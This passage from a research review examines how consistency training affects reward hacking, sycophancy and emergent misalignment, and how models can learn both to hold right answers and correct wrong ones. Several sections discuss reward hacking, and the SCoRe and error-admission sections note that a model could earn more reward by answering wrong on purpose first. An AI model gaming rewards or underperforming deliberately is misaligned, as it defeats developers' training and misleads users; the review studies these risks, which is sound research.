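(The paper's text gives a total of 602 runs, but these rows add up to 682. The text appears to count 80 runs for the last two methods together, where the tables have 160.)

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, had no reliable effect on spurious correlations, and usually increased sycophancy. Results varied greatly between runs. Diverse decoding, for example, reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6.

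The largest reductions may partly reflect damage to the models. Models averaged 28% after activation consistency training and 26% after bias-augmented training on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to exploit a badly designed test. However, the paper's figures conflict on this point, because the same 482 runs average 52% when grouped by method but only about 33% when grouped by model.

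The results also varied with model size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the answer-writing methods didn't reduce reward hacking in any of ten runs and increased it by 23.0 points on average, but they reduced emergent misalignment in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may hack rewards more coherently, but ten runs per fault are too few to establish this.

### What caused the changes?

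One possible cause is that the methods pick faulty answers to train on. Africa and Mani analysed this using η(s), the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. They proved that if η rises with the score, keeping the highest-scoring of several answers makes the fault more common, and choosing from more answers never weakens this effect. If η falls with the score, the fault becomes less common.

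Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and the fault appears in 60% of high-scoring answers and 40% of low-scoring ones. A single answer shows the fault half the time. The best of three answers has a low score only if all three do, which happens one time in eight. It therefore shows the fault in ⅞ × 60% + ⅛ × 40% = 57.5% of cases. If the fault were equally common at both scores, choosing the best of three would not change how often it appears.

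In most of the experiments, η was almost flat, varying by less than 10 percentage points from the lowest scores to the highest. Choosing from more answers didn't strengthen the effects either. Africa and Mani tested this for reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B, with one to 16 answers to choose from, and found that training on a single answer reduced reward hacking about as much as any other setting, or more.

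They therefore think the main cause is distribution shift, meaning that the training answers as a whole differ from what the model would normally write. For example, improved drafts may differ in style from first attempts, and training on many of them changes how the model responds in general. In line with this, training reduced reward hacking more when they replaced half of the answers with ones from another version of the 8B model. When the replacements came from a stronger 70B model, the reduction almost disappeared.

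A control experiment supports this explanation for some of the faults. Africa and Mani trained models on their own single most likely answers, without scoring, comparing or revising them. This reduced reward hacking in 14 of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 16 of 20. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average, whereas it rose by about 4 points with the five answer-writing methods. Training a model on its own output thus seems enough to reduce reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but not to increase sycophancy.

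The individual results don't fit well with Africa and Mani's conclusion that scoring and selection contribute to the rise in sycophancy. Only self-confidence and diverse decoding choose the best of several answers, and diverse decoding lowered sycophancy by 1.7 points on average. Self-refinement and self-rewarding use one final answer per question, yet raised sycophancy by 7.8 and 6.0 points. The two methods that use pairs of prompts don't select answers either, and they raised it the most.

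The control also differs from most of the methods in always picking the most likely word. When Africa and Mani compared matching runs, only multi-view training raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did. The cause of the rise therefore remains unclear.

To support their view that consistency training suppresses brittle faults and reinforces stable ones, they report that the training answers of an 8B and a 70B model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's answers to different versions of a question.

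### Copying good answers and bad ones

The effect on sycophancy also depended on the model's earlier training. The five answer-writing methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, while the average change in the instruction-tuned version was −0.2. Most people use instruction-tuned assistants, so the overall figures may exaggerate the risk in the models they use. But a developer who trains a base model for consistency before tuning it as an assistant could still make it more sycophantic.

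Irpan and colleagues reported that consistency training helps stop sycophancy, which seems to contradict Africa and Mani's results. The answers that the models copied may explain the difference. Suppose a plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7, and a biased prompt adds that the user thinks it is 14. A model that answers 7 to the plain prompt but 14 to the biased one will improve if it learns to give its answer to the plain prompt both times.

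According to Africa and Mani, Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose responses to plain prompts were usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were already highly sycophantic, and they write that the responses these models copied were often sycophantic too. This explanation is incomplete. A plain question such as the one about 56 and 21 contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so it isn't obvious what sycophantic behaviour the model could have copied from its answer.

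### How far this bears on doubling down

None of these methods trains a model to respond to its own earlier answer in a conversation. ConsistRM uses past verdicts to calculate the reward but doesn't include them in the model's input. Self-refinement prompts the model with its draft and an instruction to improve it, but then trains the model on only the original question and the improved answer.

The rise in sycophancy isn't evidence of doubling down either, because a sycophantic model changes its answer too easily when a user disagrees. The majority-vote results are more relevant. They confirm that rewarding self-agreement can turn a slight preference for a wrong answer into near certainty, but they don't show that the model would then keep that answer when given good evidence against it.

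Two experiments described earlier did train models with their previous replies in context. Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded models for matching a character's written description, and Kim and colleagues stopped repeated answers from drifting without new evidence. Neither experiment tested whether training made a model less likely to correct a factual mistake.

In the work described here, no one rewarded a model for matching its own visible answers to factual questions and then measured its correction rate. Researchers could do this by training three copies of a model on the same two-turn conversations, with new evidence between the turns. The first copy would earn a reward only for a true final answer, the second would earn that reward plus a bonus of 0.3 for matching its first answer, and the third would earn a reward only for matching. The researchers would then test all three on new questions,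 with some evidence that supports the first answer and some that contradicts it.

By the earlier incentive argument, with two possible answers, the copy with the bonus should keep its first answer when the new one is less than 65% likely to be right. In that case, the copy rewarded only for matching should almost never switch. Repeating the test with the first answer hidden would show whether a copy had learned to repeat what it sees or had become more confident in the wrong answer. It would also matter whether first answers became more accurate, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to correct.

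## Can a model learn both to hold a right answer and to drop a wrong one?

A model may abandon right answers and correct wrong ones for the same reason, which is a general readiness to change its answers under pressure. If so, training it to stand firm could also stop it from correcting mistakes. If the two behaviors have separate causes, developers could train a model to abandon fewer right answers and correct more wrong ones.

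Lee tested four open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters by challenging their answers with only "Are you sure?" The models picked their first answers without reasoning, then replied to the challenge within a set length. Lee read each final choice from the probabilities of the four option letters.

### When a challenge makes a model more accurate

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the cave rate and c the correction rate. The challenge changes the model's accuracy by

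Δ = (1 − a)c − ak.

The first term counts the wrong answers the model corrects, and the second counts the right answers it makes wrong. For Qwen3-4B with full-length replies, the example used earlier, a is 0.66, c is 0.432 and k is 0.136, so the challenge raises accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

Setting Δ to zero gives the break-even accuracy, c/(c + k). A challenge raises accuracy if the model's first answers are less accurate than this and lowers it if they are more accurate. Qwen3-4B's break-even accuracy is 0.432/0.568, or 76%, well above the 66% it scored at first, so the challenge helped. OLMo-2 7B first got 76.6% of a set of school science questions right, which is above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%. It lost 1.2 points after the challenge, though a loss this small could be due to chance.

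The rule is arithmetic, so it holds for every model, but both rates must be measured before it can be used to predict the effect of a challenge. It also shows why firmness matters more in accurate models. A model that is right 66% of the time gains from a challenge if its correction rate is at least twice its cave rate. At 95% accuracy, the correction rate would have to be more than 19 times the cave rate.

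### What longer replies change

Lee repeated the tests with a short and a long limit on reply length. The short limit was 96 tokens for the Qwen models and 256 for OLMo, and the long limit was 1,024. MMLU is the general-knowledge test, and ARC is the set of science questions.

| Model and test | Cave rate, short → long | Correction rate, short → long | Change in accuracy (points), short → long |
|---|---|---|---|
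| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 8.4% → 13.6% | 12.3% → 43.2% | −1.3 → +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 13.0% → 12.6% | 21.8% → 43.1% | −2.6 → +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 3.6% → 3.6% | 21.3% → 49.6% | −0.1 → +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 16.9% → 19.7% | 27.3% → 33.7% | +1.2 → +2.2 |

Longer replies greatly increased corrections in the Qwen models but had much less effect on caving. With only short replies, the challenge would have seemed to do nothing useful.

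Brief answers also fared badly in *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), where Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions. When a user objected without suggesting an alternative, the model abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones. At those rates, such objections would improve accuracy only if the model started below a break-even accuracy of about 20%, and it started at 60%.

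The models in Lee's comparison gave their first answers without reasoning, so a long reply to the challenge was also their first chance to work through the question. Lee doesn't report what happens when a model gets the same space to reason without being challenged, so it isn't clear how much the challenge itself contributed. A model that reasons before its first answer would presumably have fewer easy mistakes left to correct.

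Lee also tested whether the same internal signal underlies both correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones. Lee trained a probe on a model's internal activity just after the challenge to predict which wrong answers the model would keep and which it would correct, then used the same probe to predict which right answers the model would abandon. With short replies, the probe did better than chance in all three models tested and improved on predictions from the model's initial confidence alone, but with long replies it added nothing to those predictions. The model's activity at that point doesn't depend on how long the reply may be, so the difference must come from what the model works out while writing.

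Caving and correcting therefore look like two separate tendencies when a model can reason before it answers, but like a single tendency when it can't. In one experiment, Lee acted on the tendency directly by steering Qwen3-4B's internal activity towards the pattern associated with keeping right answers. Caving fell from 6.1% to zero, but corrections also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't change. Steering had little or no effect of its own on the two other models. To save computing time, Lee ran the Qwen tests with replies that contained no reasoning, so the results don't show how steering would affect a model that can reason before it answers.

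Lee then applied the push only where a second probe predicted that the first answer was right. This improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, whereas applying the push only where the first answer was actually right improved it by 6.9. The main obstacle was telling right answers from wrong ones.

All of these results come from small, compressed models that answered multiple-choice questions and were challenged once, with a message that contained no information. Larger models may behave differently, and so may models of any size when given a real argument.

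### The price of training firmness alone

One common remedy for sycophancy is to fine-tune a model on examples in which it disagrees with mistaken users, but this can also make the model reject valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly, and added a message from a user who hesitantly suggested the right answer. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections.

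A model that agreed with everybody would have a 100% acceptance rate, so the table also includes a test of firmness, in which the user's question contains a mistake and the model should still answer correctly. The figures are for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Right despite the user's mistake | Accepts valid corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning, no training | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 21.6% | 46.7% |
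| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART, their own method | 50.3% | 79.6% |

The fine-tuned model accepted most of the mistakes and rejected most of the corrections. Beigi and colleagues report no acceptance rate for untrained models that answer normally, so the drop from 73.3% to 46.7% only roughly measures the damage.

SMART rewards good reasoning about what the user has said instead of rewarding disagreement. A search program first builds a tree of possible lines of reasoning for each question, and adds more branches where the model is unsure how to continue. Every step then receives a progress reward equal to the uncertainty it removes:

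(uncertainty about the answer before the step) − (uncertainty after it).

A complete line of reasoning earns the sum of these rewards, plus 1 if its final answer is correct. In the second stage, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring lines of reasoning.

The progress reward would be risky without the reward for a correct final answer. Beigi and colleagues approximate uncertainty by how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers, and that spread also shrinks when the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The reward for correctness distinguishes this from real progress, so SMART needs an answer key during training. SMART did better than training on final answers alone, which suggests that rewarding the steps helped, although the two methods also differed in how they produced the reasoning.

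### Practising both directions

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had already made the case for teaching firmness and openness together. Their training examples came from arguments between two small models about trivia questions:

1. The models answer separately and then take turns. At each turn, a program generates several alternative replies, some of them from prompts that tell the model to give way or to resist.
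2. A reply earns a point if its answer is right, plus all the points earned by the replies that follow from it. "I disagree" can therefore score well if it leads to right answers later.
3. The program pairs alternative replies that give different answers, and training makes the higher-scoring one more likely.

The researchers trained a model on equal numbers of examples in which it should resist persuasion and examples in which it should accept it, then compared the result with training on only one kind. Half of the test cases challenged a right answer the model had given, and the other half offered it a right answer to replace a wrong one. The table shows how often the model's final answer was right.

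| Training | 8B model, should resist | 8B model, should accept | 70B model, should resist | 70B model, should accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Both models are versions of Llama 3.1. Training only to resist made the smaller model firmer but eliminated most of its corrections. It did not make the larger model firmer, partly because that model learned to refuse to answer in some runs. Balanced training beat one-sided training in every column.

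Training the 70B model only to resist lowered its initial accuracy from 73% to 44%. A test of firmness alone could have missed this, because the model lost just 0.4 points when a user asked "Are you sure?", compared with 33 for the untrained model. The model trained in both directions started at 73.2% and finished at 73.4%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict with 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8B model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave its own answer and the alternative. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned roughly the rule Akyürek and colleagues used to settle contradictions, which is to keep the more probable claim. It therefore keeps a wrong answer to which it gives the higher probability, unless a good argument changes the probabilities.

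### Rewarding the correction itself

Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily teach a model to revise its answers. Kumar and colleagues rewarded only correct second attempts, and their model still learned to leave most answers unchanged. However, the model received no new evidence between attempts, so it had less reason to change an answer than it would after a good objection.

Training a model on collected examples of successful corrections made it better at repairing the mistakes in those examples. But as training went on, it got worse at repairing its own mistakes, which had changed by then. Kumar and colleagues concluded that a model has to practise on the errors it currently makes.

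Their method, SCoRe, does this in two stages. The first rewards a correct second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write. The model can't succeed by simply improving its first answer, so it has to learn to revise. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second,

α × (r₂ − r₁),

where each r is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose α is 2. A model that corrects a mistake earns 3 in total, one that keeps a right answer earns 2, one that keeps a wrong answer earns 0, and one that spoils a right answer earns −1.

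On these figures, a model would earn the most reward by getting its first attempt wrong on purpose. The same is true for any α above 1, which is what Kumar and colleagues recommend. Their model shows no sign of having exploited this loophole, since its first attempts became more accurate. But the risk is real, because rewards for improvement made first attempts worse in the code-revision experiments described earlier.

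Kumar and colleagues report changes as shares of all problems. Dividing by the number of right or wrong first attempts gives the cave and correction rates:

| Test | Cave rate, before → after | Correction rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30% → 2% | 10% → 15% |
| Programming | 9% → 6% | 17% → 32% |

The model got better at both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones on both tests, so the two aims don't conflict here. In mathematics, though, almost all of the gain came from keeping right answers. Before training, accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts; afterwards, it rose by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. Removing either the first training stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain between attempts.

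### Rewarding the right set of beliefs

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark that tests whether a model changes its mind exactly when the evidence requires it, which none of these methods does. The model starts with a list of possible explanations and, after every message, must name all those that still fit the evidence. A program works out the correct set each time.

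In one task, Rule Discovery, the explanations are rules about three numbers, and each message reports whether a triple obeys the hidden rule. In the other, Circuit Diagnosis, the explanations are faults, such as an open switch, and the messages report instrument readings. A made-up example uses three of the benchmark's rules: the numbers ascend, their sum is over 10, or the largest exceeds the smallest by at most 5.

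| Message | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|
| 3, 8, 1 breaks the rule | Ascending; difference at most 5 |
| 4, 5, 6 obeys it | Ascending; difference at most 5 |
| −1, 7, 8 obeys it | Ascending |
| Correction: −1, 7, 8 breaks it | Difference at most 5 |

The second message fits both remaining rules, so the model should repeat its answer. After the correction, it should drop the only rule it had left and return to one it had ruled out.

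Xu and colleagues measure three failures:

- A failed stay means changing the set when new evidence leaves it the same.
- A failed update means giving the wrong set after a correction.
- A failed isolation means getting the set wrong because of an irrelevant remark, such as praise for a wrong rule or a confident assertion that it is correct.

They trained models with reinforcement learning, using the overlap between the model's set and the correct one as the reward:

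(number of explanations in both sets) / (number in either set).

After the correction in the example, answering "difference at most 5" earns 1, giving both that rule and "ascending" earns ½, and answering only "ascending" earns 0. An agreement reward would instead give the full score for answering only "ascending". The training included messages that called for keeping an answer and messages that called for changing it, but no irrelevant remarks.

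The table shows failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B. A case counts as failed if the model fails in any of three attempts, so the rates are higher than for a single attempt.

| | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |
| With detailed instructions | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 81.4% |
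| Trained on rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 34.9% |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 15.9% | 16.3% |

Failures to stay and failures to update both fell, even on the task the model hadn't practised. This is the best evidence so far that one reward can teach both firmness and openness. Resistance to irrelevant remarks also improved without any training on them, and scores on general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed. Instructions on how to handle evidence mostly didn't work. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed 97% to 99% of cases before training. After training on rules, it failed none of the stay cases and 2% of the update cases in that task.

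When Xu and colleagues rewarded only exactly correct sets, the Qwen3.5-9B model trained on rules failed an average of 31.1% of cases across the six measures, compared with 18.1% with the overlap reward, which gives partial credit.

BeliefTrack is easier than ordinary conversation in several ways. Every message is clearly either evidence or noise, corrections are labeled, and a program can compute the right set of beliefs at every turn. Real users mix facts with opinions and doubts, and Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter too much could ignore legitimate feedback. They also didn't test the model with its earlier answers hidden, so the results don't show how many of the original failures came from sticking to those answers and how many from poor reasoning. Larger models do better but still make mistakes. In a pilot with 135 rule problems containing irrelevant remarks, GPT-5.2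 had an error rate of 20.0%.

### Hiding or shortening the earlier answer

All the training methods above use a grounded reward. Developers without one can still change what the model sees, so that an earlier mistake has less influence on later answers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the simplest way of hiding a model's earlier replies from it, on tasks in which the user reveals the requirements a few at a time. They took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had it write the final reply again. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance rose by an average of 0.027 across five models, with large differences between tasks. In a smaller sample, the gain was the same when the replacements were padded to the length of the original replies, so it didn't come from a shorter input.

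A small average can hide a few damaging replies. Li and colleagues therefore took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when given the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing. Some of these conversations would have improved on a second try anyway, because the researchers had picked them for going badly. But in a check on one model, Qwen3-14B, the replacements helped more than rerunning the conversation.

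Users often refer back to what a model wrote, so deleting its earlier replies makes some later ones worse. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, measured this effect on real conversations with four models, using GPT-5 to compare the replies. Removing all of the model's earlier replies lowered quality modestly. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the full text, while using about an eighth of the context. In one conversation, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that didn't suit the new method when it could see its old code, but got the program right when it couldn't.

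Huang and colleagues judged the general quality of replies, not how often models corrected their mistakes. A summary may still keep a wrong answer and drop the working that would have exposed it. Hiding the whole answer avoids that problem, but Kumaran and colleagues found that it left Gemma far too willing to follow bad advice.

### Asking again in a fresh conversation

A developer can have the model check its answer in a new conversation. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then asked the same model to review them. Song scored the reviews with F1, which is high only if a review finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms.

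| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, finished work only | 28.6% |
| Original conversation, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh conversation, work and original request | 23.8% |
| Original conversation, second review | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh conversation was clearly better than a second review in the original one, but not clearly better than a single review there. Song had earlier claimed that it beat a single review, but withdrew the claim after finding that one set of records couldn't be verified. Language may also explain some of the advantage over a second review, because the model wrote its reviews in Korean in the original conversation and in English in the fresh one. A fresh review requires one extra session, which may cost less than continuing a long conversation. The fresh reviews found only 27% of the errors.

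A new conversation can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Tran took 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice and asked them again in a fresh chat, and the model got none right. This was almost inevitable, because the model always picked its most likely next word and so had little chance of changing its answer. When the user stated the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording.

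Tran also gave several models a sentence from a reference document. The sentence repaired 67% to 76% of such persistent errors if it contained the answer, and at most 12% if it didn't. Sentences without the answer also overturned up to 70% of right answers. How much openness to evidence helps therefore depends on the quality of the evidence, and a developer who can't check the answer may not be able to check the evidence either.

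### Changing what the reward counts

Another approach keeps the consistency score but has the judge accept an open retraction as consistent. None of the studies above trained a model this way, but it would raise the line-to-line score in the earlier five-turn conversation, where a model that corrected itself at turn 3 scored 1/4. If the judge accepted the retraction but still compared later replies with the old mistake, the score would be 2/4. If the judge also ignored the withdrawn statements, it would be 4/4.

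This removes the penalty for correcting a mistake but gives the model no reason to correct one, because never correcting it also scores 4/4. A model that apologised and abandoned a right answer would get full marks too. The judge would also have to tell whether the model had actually retracted its answer or had only made a polite concession. In Lee's tests, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as an apology, but it abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers.

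Developers could instead give a separate bonus for admitting an error. If every admission earned the bonus, a model could make mistakes just to admit them. Suppose a right first answer earns f, a right final answer earns 1, and admitting a real mistake earns b. A model that is right from the start earns f + 1, while one that makes a mistake, admits it and corrects it earns 1 + b. For the first model to earn more, b must be smaller than f.

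Among the methods tested here, SCoRe's bonus is the closest to a bonus for admitting an error, though it rewards the correction rather than the admission. With f equal to 1, the same condition requires α to be below 1. Both kinds of bonus require knowing which first answers were wrong, so developers would need verified answers to their training questions.
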